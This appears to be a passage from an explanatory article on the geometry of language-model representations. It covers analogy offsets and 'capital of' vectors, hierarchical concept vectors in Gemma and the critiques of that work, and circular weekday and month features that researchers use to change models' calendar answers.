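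Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones. Their score is the probability that two true offsets are more alike than two shuffled offsets, so 0.5 is chance. Word2vec scored 0.85 for inflections such as plurals and 0.68 for derived words, but only 0.56 for encyclopedic relations (such as capitals and animal sounds) and 0.54 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms. So the offsets do show regularity, but mostly for grammatical relations. The encyclopedic figure is an average, so capitals alone may score higher.

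### Adding "capital of" inside a model

A researcher does the subtraction when using word2vec to complete an analogy. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for similar arithmetic in language models' own calculations. They studied six models, from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to BLOOM, with 176 billion. The main tasks were naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, capitalising colour words ("brown" to "Brown") and putting verbs in the past tense. Each prompt contained one solved example.

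They followed the calculation with the logit lens, which scores the vocabulary against the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. For a prompt about the capital of Poland, the top word in GPT2-Medium was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. On average across tasks and models, the input to the relation also appeared before its output, and this pattern was clearer in the larger models.

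The switch from Poland to Warsaw came from the feed-forward part of layer 19, which adds a vector $o$ to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{Warsaw}} = x_{\text{Poland}} + o .$$

If $o$ means "capital of", it should also turn China into Beijing. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated and then cut off just before "China". Without intervention, the model continues the pattern and predicts "China". When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward layers from about layer 18 to the end with the vector taken from the Poland prompt, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

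| Transplanted vector | Correct answer becomes the top word | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalise | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The average results are better than the first column suggests. The correct capital rose from roughly 10th place to 3rd, and the capitals of US states, which were not used to find the vector, rose from 17th to 4th. Subtracting the capitalisation vector produced lower case, as expected of a constant offset. In the larger GPT-J, capitalisation transferred well, but the other two vectors had weaker effects. The paper's abstract says that models "sometimes" use this mechanism, which is a fairer summary than its title.

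Adding $o$ just before the final scoring changes a given word's score by the same amount whatever the prompt, as with Park and colleagues' gender vector (leaving aside the final rescaling). The vector can therefore raise capitals above other words, but the choice of Beijing over Warsaw has to come from the activation for China. A prism would explain that choice, but so would a general closeness between each country and its capital, which is the $c\cdot d$ term again. Merullo and colleagues report that the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia, an error that a push towards capitals in general would produce.

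### Relations that do not fit

Models do not always need the mechanism. When the prompt already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" appeared in GPT2-Medium by layer 16, without "Poland" appearing before it. When Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of BLOOM's feed-forward layers, its accuracy on the colour task dropped by 73 percent, to 1 percent, if it had to capitalise the word, but by only 17 percent if it could copy the word unchanged. They conclude that feed-forward layers recall facts learned in training, while attention copies from the text.

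A constant offset cannot represent a relation that gives different inputs the same answer. Spanish is the official language of both Argentina and Spain, so if adding $v$ to either country's vector gave the vector for Spanish, the two countries would have the same vector. GPT2-Medium still named the official language correctly 71 percent of the time, and a person's nationality, another relation of this kind, 73 percent of the time. In neither task did the input word become the model's top prediction before the answer did, so the model must find the answers another way. One-to-one relations don't always show this pattern either, since noun plurals showed it only some of the time.

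Opposites fail for a different reason. If possible plus $v$ is impossible, and impossible plus $v$ is possible, then $2v=0$, so $v$ must be zero. Yet *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes vectors that are extracted from a model's activations on example prompts and make the model produce antonyms when added to its activations in other contexts. Such a vector can act as an instruction that later layers carry out, so a right answer after adding a vector doesn't prove there is a prism. Merullo and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection because they replaced the feed-forward layers through to the end of the model, leaving only attention to do further processing.

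### Looking for the parallelogram in newer models

Recent work has looked for parallelograms in activations themselves, with mixed results. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that plain arithmetic fails because activations hold too much besides meaning, such as spelling. Llama-2-7B has some attention heads that copy the meaning of earlier words and others that copy their exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues summed the weight matrices of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads, used the sum to transform each word's activation, and did the arithmetic on the transformed activations. In their main comparison, this raised accuracy from 47 percent on raw activations to 80 percent. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself when given five examples.

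The matrices of the token-copying heads worked better for spelling, where "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gave "dancing". A word can thus belong to one prism by meaning and to another, in a different subspace, by spelling. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions did not hurt accuracy on the tasks tested.

The test was easier than Linzen's because the only candidates were the words in the task, but harder because the words in the question seem to have been allowed as answers. When the arithmetic failed on verb forms, the nearest word was often one of those in the question. The result shows that a parallelogram is present in what these heads pass on, but Feucht and colleagues did not alter the parallelogram to see whether the model's answers would change.

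Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence of parallelograms in models' activations. They gave 846 analogies to six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and asked people to rate the models' answers alongside answers from humans. The models' answers got slightly higher ratings on average, mainly because people gave more weak answers. The models' answers also formed better parallelograms in GloVe, a set of static word vectors, and answers that formed better parallelograms there got higher ratings. Parallelograms in the activations of the four open models predicted the ratings far less well, with standardised coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09, against 0.19 for GloVe. A model can therefore give answers that fit a parallelogram in GloVe without having a clear one in its own activations. But Liu and colleagues tested raw activations, where Feucht and colleagues also found the arithmetic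 unreliable, so the negative result may not carry over to the right subspace. Many of the analogies (beggar is to poverty as child is to what?) are also looser than those between countries and their capitals.

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, searched for such subspaces using principal components. For each component, they tried to predict an answer's position from those of the question word $q$ and the separator $s$, the punctuation before the answer:

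$$a=\alpha q+\beta s+\gamma .$$

Across six models and six tasks, the three best fits had an average $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.99. Shuffling the answers reduced this average to 0.02 or less.

This is weaker evidence for prisms than it appears. The formula also fits antonyms, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.86, even though antonyms cannot have a constant offset. They can fit because $\alpha$ is free to take any value, and with $\alpha=-1$ the formula describes a reflection, which maps each word in a pair to the other. A good fit might also come from an example's position in the prompt, since its question, separator and answer share that position and shuffling breaks the link.

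Lee and Vijayan also disturbed the last separator along the three best-fitting components. In four models and three tasks, this changed at least 70 percent of answers in all but one case, while equally large disturbances along the worst-fitting components changed at most 25 percent. The output therefore depends on the best-fitting components, but to show that the model does the algebra, a disturbance would have to produce the specific answer the formula predicts.

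The clearest case of a model learning to add an offset comes from an artificial task. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained very small transformers on two groups of invented entities with matching relations, and held back some of the pairs that linked an entity to its counterpart. The models first memorised the facts, then learned to chain them, and only later found the missing counterparts. By then the vector for the linking token $f$ had come to point from each entity $e$ towards its counterpart $e'$, so that

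$$e' \approx e + f .$$

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical account of a similar step, in which a transformer extracts a task vector from its prompt and adds it to the question word.

Minegishi and colleagues then gave Google's Gemma 2 models a similar puzzle in the prompt. In the later layers, counterparts moved closer together as the correct answer became more likely. Their main measure in this experiment adds up the squared distances between counterparts, so it can show that counterparts are close but not that the edges joining them are parallel. A perfect prism would score badly if those edges were long. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational.

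Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied how three open models process analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They discarded every question that a model could answer without the first pair or without "Jane Austen", which addresses much of Linzen's objection. When a model answered correctly, the activations for "Jane Austen" and "1984" usually encoded the relation "author of" in the middle and upper layers, but this relation was missing much more often when the model failed.

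Supplying the relation was often not enough. Replacing the first pair in a failed analogy with one from a successful analogy changed the model's behaviour in at most 38.4 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, patching activations to help information pass from the first pair to the second corrected up to 38.1 percent of the answers. Blocking the last token's access to "Persuasion" made little difference, but the model could still be subtracting one title from one author, because "Jane Austen" comes later in the sentence and its activation could already contain the result.

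## How are categories and hierarchies arranged?

Prisms and gender directions both depend on pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen". "Animal" has no natural partner, because its only opposite is "not an animal", which covers unrelated things such as foods, actions and countries. Animals also belong to nested categories. A robin is a bird, an animal and an organism, and a single pair of opposites does not show how those three categories are related.

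Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended their earlier theory of directions to categories and hierarchies. The theory represents "animal" as a vector with a definite length, and a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a simplex with one corner for each. The vector for a child concept such as "bird" is the vector for its parent, "animal", plus a refinement at right angles to it. Like the earlier theory, this one applies only to the last layer and uses whitened unembeddings, so that the same vector can be used both to read a concept and to steer it.

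### From a direction to a vector

Write $g(y)$ for the whitened unembedding of token $y$, and $a$ for the animal vector. Adding $a$ to the final activation changes the log-odds of $y_1$ against $y_0$ by

$$a\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big).$$

The earlier definition required only that steering towards one concept leave causally separable concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues add that it must not favour one subordinate concept over another. For example, steering towards "animal" should not favour mammals over birds. If it did, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

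It follows that "dog" and "cat" must have the same inner product with $a$, because otherwise adding $a$ would favour one over the other. The same goes for any two words that are not animals, such as "sandwich" and "France". But "dog" must gain on "sandwich", so its inner product with $a$ must be larger. That leaves just two values, one for animals and one for everything else. Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes no probabilities, so one can set the lower value to zero, and then choose the length of $a$ so that

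$$a\cdot g(y)=\begin{cases}|a|^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every animal word now projects onto the line through $a$ at the tip of $a$, so in this theory a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. Because concepts now have lengths as well as directions, it makes sense to add and subtract them.

### Why the refinement is perpendicular

Let $o$, $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for organism, animal and bird. The difference $b-a$ has an inner product of $|b|^2-|a|^2$ with "robin", $-|a|^2$ with "dog" and 0 with "sandwich". Adding $b-a$ to an activation therefore favours birds over other animals and does not change the odds between any two non-animals. So $b-a$ represents the contrast between birds and other animals.

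Both sides of that contrast are animals, so steering with $a$ must leave it alone. Under the causal inner product, this means that the two vectors are perpendicular:

$$a\cdot(b-a)=0 .$$

The argument depends most on this step. The words "robin" and "dog" must have the same inner product with $a$. Extending this requirement to a statement about $b-a$ means assuming that the vector used to steer the bird contrast can also be used to measure it, which the causal inner product is supposed to guarantee.

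"Bird" is therefore "animal" plus a perpendicular part, and Pythagoras gives $|b-a|^2=|b|^2-|a|^2$. The same reasoning applies to organism and animal, and to organism and bird. Adding up the two steps down the hierarchy gives

$$|a-o|^2+|b-a|^2=\big(|a|^2-|o|^2\big)+\big(|b|^2-|a|^2\big)=|b|^2-|o|^2=|b-o|^2 .$$

By the converse of Pythagoras's theorem, the step from organism to animal is perpendicular to the step from animal to bird.

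The vectors $o=(3,0,0)$, $a=(3,2,0)$ and $b=(3,2,1)$ fit this pattern. Each level keeps the previous level's coordinates and adds a nonzero one on a new axis. The refinement from "animal" to "bird", $b-a=(0,0,1)$, is perpendicular to the "animal" vector $a$, but the "bird" vector $b$ is nearly parallel to $a$, with a cosine of 0.96.

### Categories as simplices

Park and colleagues treat the vectors for a set of alternatives as the corners of a shape. They prove that the shape is a simplex (a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four, and so on) if the alternatives exclude one another and the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no move along it could make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird". In a triangle, a move towards the fish corner at right angles to the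 opposite side makes "fish" more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. The corners of a simplex have no order, so it suits kinds of animal better than months.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, whose unembeddings have 2,048 dimensions. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges the senses of English words in a hierarchy. For each concept, they looked for a direction along which the projections of its words have a high average and a small spread. They used that average as the length of the concept's vector.

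They first checked whether such vectors exist. They fitted each vector to 70 percent of a concept's words and projected the other 30 percent onto it. The held-out words landed close to the tip of the vector, as the theory predicts, and random words landed close to zero. When they shuffled the unembeddings, giving each word another word's vector, the held-out words also landed near zero.

They then calculated the effect of adding a contrast between two parent categories to the final activation. The entries below are mean changes in log-odds, with standard deviations over pairs of words.

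| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Subordinate contrast | Effect on the subordinate contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The large effects in the second column are partly guaranteed, because this calculation used vectors fitted to all of each concept's words. The effects in the last column average near zero, but their standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically change about threefold, in one direction or the other. As with the gender vector, these numbers are the same for every prompt.

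The main prediction also held across the noun hierarchy, where the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero. The same was true for verbs and for the larger LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were not close to zero.

### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* that these results are trivial in a space with so many dimensions. They ran Park and colleagues' code on a set of emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. The nonsense categories formed simplices, like the animal categories, and showed similar perpendicularity. The animal categories still showed both patterns when Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones.

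The simplices are the easiest part to explain. Three random points form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, which practically never happens in 2,048 dimensions. With only a hundred words per category, the fitting procedure can also find a direction along which those words land close together, whatever they mean. The held-out words can distinguish a real category from a nonsense one, but the published pictures of animal simplices can't, because they show words used in the fitting.

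Whitening explains much of the perpendicularity. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its unembeddings exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then obey the theorem. Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six letters, of which the first three are "bleggs" and the first alone is a "lant". Give the letters perpendicular vectors of length 1, and represent each category by the average of its members:

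$$p=\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0,0\right),\qquad c=(1,0,0,0,0,0).$$

Then $p\cdot c=\tfrac13$ and $|p|^2=\tfrac13$, so $p\cdot(c-p)=0$. The lant is a blegg plus a perpendicular refinement, although neither word means anything. (The post adds up the three vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this relation. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' theory requires.)

Gemma's 256,000 token unembeddings can't all be perpendicular to each other in 2,048 dimensions, but whitening makes them nearly so on average. After whitening, $n$-dimensional vectors have an average squared length of $n$, and their squared inner product, averaged over all pairs, is also $n$. If the vectors have similar lengths, a typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.022 for Gemma, the same as for random vectors. This holds for any table of unembeddings, trained or not. Because this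 is only an average, a small number of related words, such as "dog" and "cat", can still be much more alike.

### What survives the critique

Kiho Park replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. That version had argued that joy and sadness, as opposites, should point in opposite directions, but its plot showed them as perpendicular. Park pointed out that the plot never estimated a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, their cosine was 0.22. A positive cosine makes sense if each vector is a shared "emotion" vector plus a refinement, in which case any opposition should be between the refinements. The critics were still worried about steering, because subtracting sadness from an activation would not add joy.

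Park accepted that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the final version of the paper has more. One of them replaces each parent with a random concept, and the cosines are then far from zero. If $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $p$ and $c-p$ is −0.71 because $c-p$ contains $-p$, so this baseline is less informative than it sounds. The result shows that a real child shares something with its parent, but the lant also shares something with the blegg.

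The shuffled unembeddings are a better control, and at first they supported the critics. A shuffled "mammal" might contain the vectors of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent might contain those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". These shuffled concepts were as perpendicular as the real ones. Park and colleagues show that this comes from set inclusion (the parent's words include all the child's words), as in the blegg example.

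To remove this effect, they estimated each concept from its own random 70 percent of words, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The real concepts stayed close to perpendicular, but the shuffled ones moved to cosines of around −0.2, about nine times the typical size for random vectors. This is because real animal words share a component, so different samples of them have much the same average. Unrelated words have no such component, so their average depends on which words are sampled.

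This counters the claim that the result comes purely from dimension and whitening. The result is still modest, because perpendicularity requires only that the words in a child category be as strongly "animal" as animal words in general. Animals whose names begin with A to M should pass that test too, although they are not a natural category. The test is therefore better evidence that "animal" is a coherent group than of how the model divides that group.

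The similarity between siblings is better evidence of a hierarchy. "Mammal" and "bird" share no words, so their vectors can't be alike because one set of words includes the other. In Gemma's real unembeddings, concepts closer together in WordNet, including siblings, tended to have higher cosine similarity. After shuffling, siblings were almost perpendicular. This supports the idea that siblings share a component from their parent, but the pattern would look much the same if related words just tended to have similar vectors. Nava and Wyart derive hierarchical geometry from word co-occurrence without requiring concepts to be exactly perpendicular.

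Papers also disagree about whether whitening reveals structure or removes it. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the positions of words matched people's ratings of their meanings less well after whitening. It argues that the overlaps between directions are part of the meaning. But *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a two-level SAE on unembeddings and got meaningful features only after whitening.

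Park and colleagues conclude that the vectors for animal, mammal and bird could be hard for SAEs in general to separate, because they point in similar directions. They say a dictionary with entries for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would avoid the overlap and be just as easy to interpret.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Park and colleagues' method cannot handle the middle layers or names that span several tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. Their data covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and included chains such as Osaka to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. They kept only the relations that a model got right in a multiple-choice test.

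For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they approximated the model's own step from child to parent with a linear map,

$$\text{parent}\approx W\,\text{child}+b .$$

The matrix $W$ gives the amount by which each number in a later activation changes when each number in the child's activation changes slightly, averaged over examples. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy has its own map. A prism is the special case in which $W$ leaves the child's activation unchanged and $b$ is the constant offset. A matrix can map both Osaka and Tokyo to Japan by discarding the differences between them, which a constant offset cannot do. The map does not require a child to be its parent plus a perpendicular refinement, so the study does not show whether the middle layers have that structure.

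Running the map backwards from a parent's activation gives a vector for, say, "part of Japan" in the space of the children. To read a child's parent, Sakata and colleagues chose the parent vector with the largest inner product. To intervene, they subtracted the vector for the true parent from the child's activation at every layer and added the vector for another. They counted a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. They tested on branches left out of the fitting, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with simple centroids of the children as a baseline, were:

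| Domain | Correct parent: map | Correct parent: centroids | Successful interventions: map | Successful interventions: centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% | 18% |

For example, the model successfully moved Silvassa, a city in India, to Japan, but failed to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player. The levels don't have to be consistent. The Chinese city of Leping was identified as part of India, while the levels above it were correctly identified as Eastern Asia and Asia.

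The centroids' poor results matter for other shapes too, because many of the reported shapes are arrangements of centroids. For people, the centroids identified the right parent 47 percent of the time but changed the model's answer in only 10 percent of cases. Even the maps' results varied between models. On a set of examples shared by four models, the maps identified the right parent for 80 percent of organisms in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four, but only 12 percent of interventions worked. In Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, the figures were 90 and 65 percent.

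The maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues restricted them to between 150 and 250 dimensions, in models with roughly 3,000 to 5,000. They call this a relatively low-dimensional subspace. It is small compared with the whole space, but less so compared with the 262 dimensions that a simplex would need for the 263 places at the country level.

They also fitted maps on one domain and tested them on another. The maps still often identified the right parent, but interventions succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. Several domains therefore share some of the information a map uses to read a hierarchy, but the parts of the activation that affect the model's answer are largely specific to each domain. The subspaces the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within them.

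Sakata and colleagues' main claim is that these separate subspaces contain similar shapes. In plots, the parent vectors clustered first by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and then by level within each branch. To compare domains with no items in common, they used persistent homology, which records how clusters and holes appear and disappear as one joins points at increasing distances. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns drawn from ordinary texts such as film reviews. But the hierarchical points were parent vectors that had passed through the inverted maps, averaging and rescaling, while the nouns were activations taken straight from the model. Some of the similarity between hierarchical domains may come from that shared processing, and maps fitted to shuffled parents would have made a fairer baseline.

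## How were loops for days and months found, and does the model use them?

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a ring, and do the same for the months. A ring fits the days because their order repeats, and a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. The researchers then changed models' answers to calendar questions by moving an activation to a different place on such a ring.

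### When does a feature need two dimensions?

A ring lies in a plane, but any two directions span a plane too. A flat cloud of points may therefore be two separate features that happen to share a plot. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if you can rotate and shift the axes so that it splits into two parts in one of these ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, as they take latitude and longitude to be.
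- The parts never occur together. Their example is a code for breeds of dog that gives each breed its own axis, since a dog has only one breed.

If no rotation does either, the feature is irreducible.

Suppose four equally common values lie at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, the corners of a square. The two coordinates depend on each other, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. But turning the axes by 45 degrees moves the corners to $(\pm0.71,\pm0.71)$, with every combination of signs equally common. The new coordinates are independent, so the square is reducible. Four equally common seasons at the corners of a perfect square would therefore fail the test, even if they were in the right order.

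Points spread evenly around a circle pass because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however you turn the axes, and no straight line meets the circle at more than two points.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index is

$$S=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b),$$

where $I(a;b)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other. The name is confusing, because a high separability index means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside one narrow, straight band. (The band extends to either side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line.) A high value suggests that many of the points belong to a simpler feature with fewer dimensions.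 An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

| Set of points | Mixture index | Separability index |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners of a square | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Artificial data, reducible | 0.64 | 0.37 bits |
| Artificial data, irreducible | 0.18 | 2.68 bits |
| Weekdays in GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.95 bits |

The square's scores follow from the definitions, and Engels and colleagues measured the others. The weekdays score between the artificial example that passes and the one that fails, partly because there are only seven of them. A line through any two of seven tight, equally common clusters already contains two sevenths of the points. Taken literally, the second condition would rule out every variable with just seven exact positions, because such a line always passes through some of the points and misses the rest. Engels and colleagues acknowledge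 that they had to relax the definitions and that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective. The scores are more useful for comparing groups of points, and the weekdays did better on both scores than a typical group from the same model.

### A superposition of small subspaces

With this definition, Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis. In their version, the features that add up to an activation are irreducible, and their small subspaces are nearly perpendicular, in the sense that

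$$|x\cdot y|\le\delta$$

for every unit vector $x$ in one and every unit vector $y$ in another, where $\delta$ is small.

This is a stricter claim than the original hypothesis. A two-dimensional feature can always be written as two one-dimensional ones, so any activation that fits the new version also fits the old one. The new version adds that some of these one-dimensional features have meaning only together. For example, a weekday ring could be described with two directions, but neither would represent anything by itself.

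Larger features also take up more room. Engels and colleagues prove that a space of $d$ dimensions can hold a number of features that grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{k}\,e^{C\delta^2 d/k^2},$$

where $k$ is the largest number of dimensions any feature has and $C$ is a constant. Doubling $k$ divides the exponent by four. Their upper limit on the number is much higher, so the true cost is unknown. If the lower limit is close to the truth, a network has a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

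### Searching an SAE's dictionary

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for irreducible features without choosing the topics in advance. It takes several dictionary entries to cover a ring, which they first tested on artificial points from a circle. An SAE with two entries had to use both for every point. With ten entries, the directions spread out around the circle, only some of them were active for any one point, and the sparsity penalty fell from 1.93 to about 1.27. Neighbouring entries point in similar directions, so high cosine similarities between neighbours can link the whole group, even though entries on opposite sides of the ring point away from each other.

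That suggests a search in three steps. First, the researchers group the dictionary entries by cosine similarity. Second, they run text through the model and the SAE and rebuild each activation using only the entries in one group, skipping tokens that activate none of them. This removes nearly everything else in the activation. Third, they plot the rebuilt activations along their principal components and look for a shape, or calculate the two indices. On artificial data containing two circles in separate planes, the method recovered both almost exactly.

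In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 entries into 1,000 groups and looked at plots of roughly half the groups. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, whose SAE had 65,536 entries, they linked each entry to its two nearest neighbours and cut every link with a cosine below 0.5. This left about 2,700 groups, of which they inspected about 2,000. If the cutoff is too low, the weekday entries end up in one giant group, and if it is too high, their group breaks up. The weekdays stay together over a fairly wide range in between.

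The plots showed the days and months in order around rings in both models, and the years of the 20th century around a ring in GPT-2. In Mistral, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. A ring is a less natural shape for the years, because 1900 does not follow 1999. An open curve that bends through several dimensions can look like part of a ring in a two-dimensional plot.

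Mendel (2024) points out in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the interesting result is the order of the days and months around their loops. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven points can go around a ring in 360 different orders, and twelve points in almost 20 million. Someone who looks at several projections might find the days in order by luck, but is much less likely to find the months in order that way.

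The clearest rings were usually in the second and third components. The first component was a kind of intensity, which also set the distance from the centre of the ring. Engels and colleagues therefore say the whole shape is perhaps best thought of as a cone. This fits Olah's picture of a separate ray for each day.

To check the plots against the two indices, they scored every GPT-2 group in up to four planes, each made of two successive components, and averaged the results. They then ranked the groups by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Out of 1,000 groups, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the indices differently, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

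The researchers had already picked out these three groups by eye, so the ranking shows that the indices broadly match human judgement, not that a high score is enough to identify a meaningful shape. The top-ranked groups also include one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B", whose points seem to cluster partly by the next token.

### Why did so few other loops turn up?

Engels and colleagues expected to find more such features. In a comment on Mendel's post, one of them describes going through thousands of plots, most of which showed nothing obviously interesting. Among the roughly 2,000 Mistral groups, only the days and months clearly stood out. The paper gives four possible reasons for finding so few: the researchers may have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may really be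 few of them.

Mendel suspects a streetlight effect, in which people find what they already know how to see. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that starts again from zero after a fixed number, as on a clock) were already known to use circles, so researchers were primed to notice more of them. One reply to the post argues that circles are the natural way to represent modular addition and would probably turn up anyway. We can learn little from either argument about shapes that a flat plot would hide.

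The evidence against the clustering is better. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that cosine similarity failed to group the entries for colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, while measures of which entries tend to be active together or separately grouped them well. Engels and colleagues had also tried grouping entries by how often they were active together, without success. This may be because entries for different parts of a ring are rarely active at the same time, so a simple count of overlaps makes them look unrelated. The search method may therefore explain at least part of the shortage.

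### Calendar arithmetic

The evidence so far shows only that the rings exist. To test whether models use them, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts whose answers depend on a given day or month, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", each after a short introductory sentence. Seven starting days and seven durations make 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months and twelve durations make 144 month prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day or month higher than all the others.

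| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing (average) | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear rings for days and months, but it does calendar arithmetic no better than chance. It may still use the rings for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next.

Llama and Mistral do much better on these prompts than on the same sums written as modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), on which both scored very low. The two models make different mistakes. Of Mistral's 37 errors across the two tasks, 30 were one day or month too early. It also got all seven "seven days from" prompts wrong, although the answer is the starting day. Llama's 20 weekday errors were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, whatever the right answer was. Both models have a ring at the starting day,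 so a ring there doesn't guarantee that the model will calculate correctly.

### Moving Monday to Thursday

The main experiment is similar to the test for use described at the start. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the researchers move the activation at the token "Monday" to Thursday's place on the ring and check whether the model's answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday.

They first have to find the plane. They collect the activations at the starting day from all the prompts and reduce them to their first five principal components. They then fit a linear probe from these five numbers to a point on a circle. Counting Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, the target for day $t$ is

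$$c(t)=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{7}\right),$$

so Monday is at $(1,0)$ and Thursday at about $(-0.90,\,0.43)$. For months, 12 replaces 7.

The new activation is

$$h^{*}=\bar h+W^{\top}P^{+}\big(c(\text{Thursday})-PW\bar h\big).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over all the prompts, $W$ extracts the five components, and $P$ is the probe that turns them into two coordinates. The pseudoinverse $P^{+}$ converts a change in those two coordinates back into a change in the five components. The result is the average activation moved to Thursday's place on the ring.

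This differs from an ordinary patch in two ways. The researchers compute the new position from the label "Thursday" and the formula for a circle, rather than copying it from a run on a Thursday prompt. They also replace everything outside the plane with the average, because the rest of the activation may hold other traces of Monday that later layers could use to restore the original answer.

They tried every other starting day or month for each prompt, which gave 294 experiments for weekdays and 1,584 for months at each layer. The measure was the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a negative number means that the new answer won. They compared the ring with these baselines:

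- Replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt with the new day. This is a rough upper limit on what a patch at that token and layer can do.
- Replacing only the five principal components and leaving the rest as it was.
- Replacing the whole activation with the average, which removes the old day without supplying a new one.

In the early layers of both models, intervening on the ring worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than replacing the five components.

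The five components include the plane of the ring, so the five-component patch replaces everything in the plane and more. Its effect is probably weaker because it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, where the model can still read the old day. If so, the ring's two dimensions are enough for the model to identify the day, but the activation also stores that information elsewhere.

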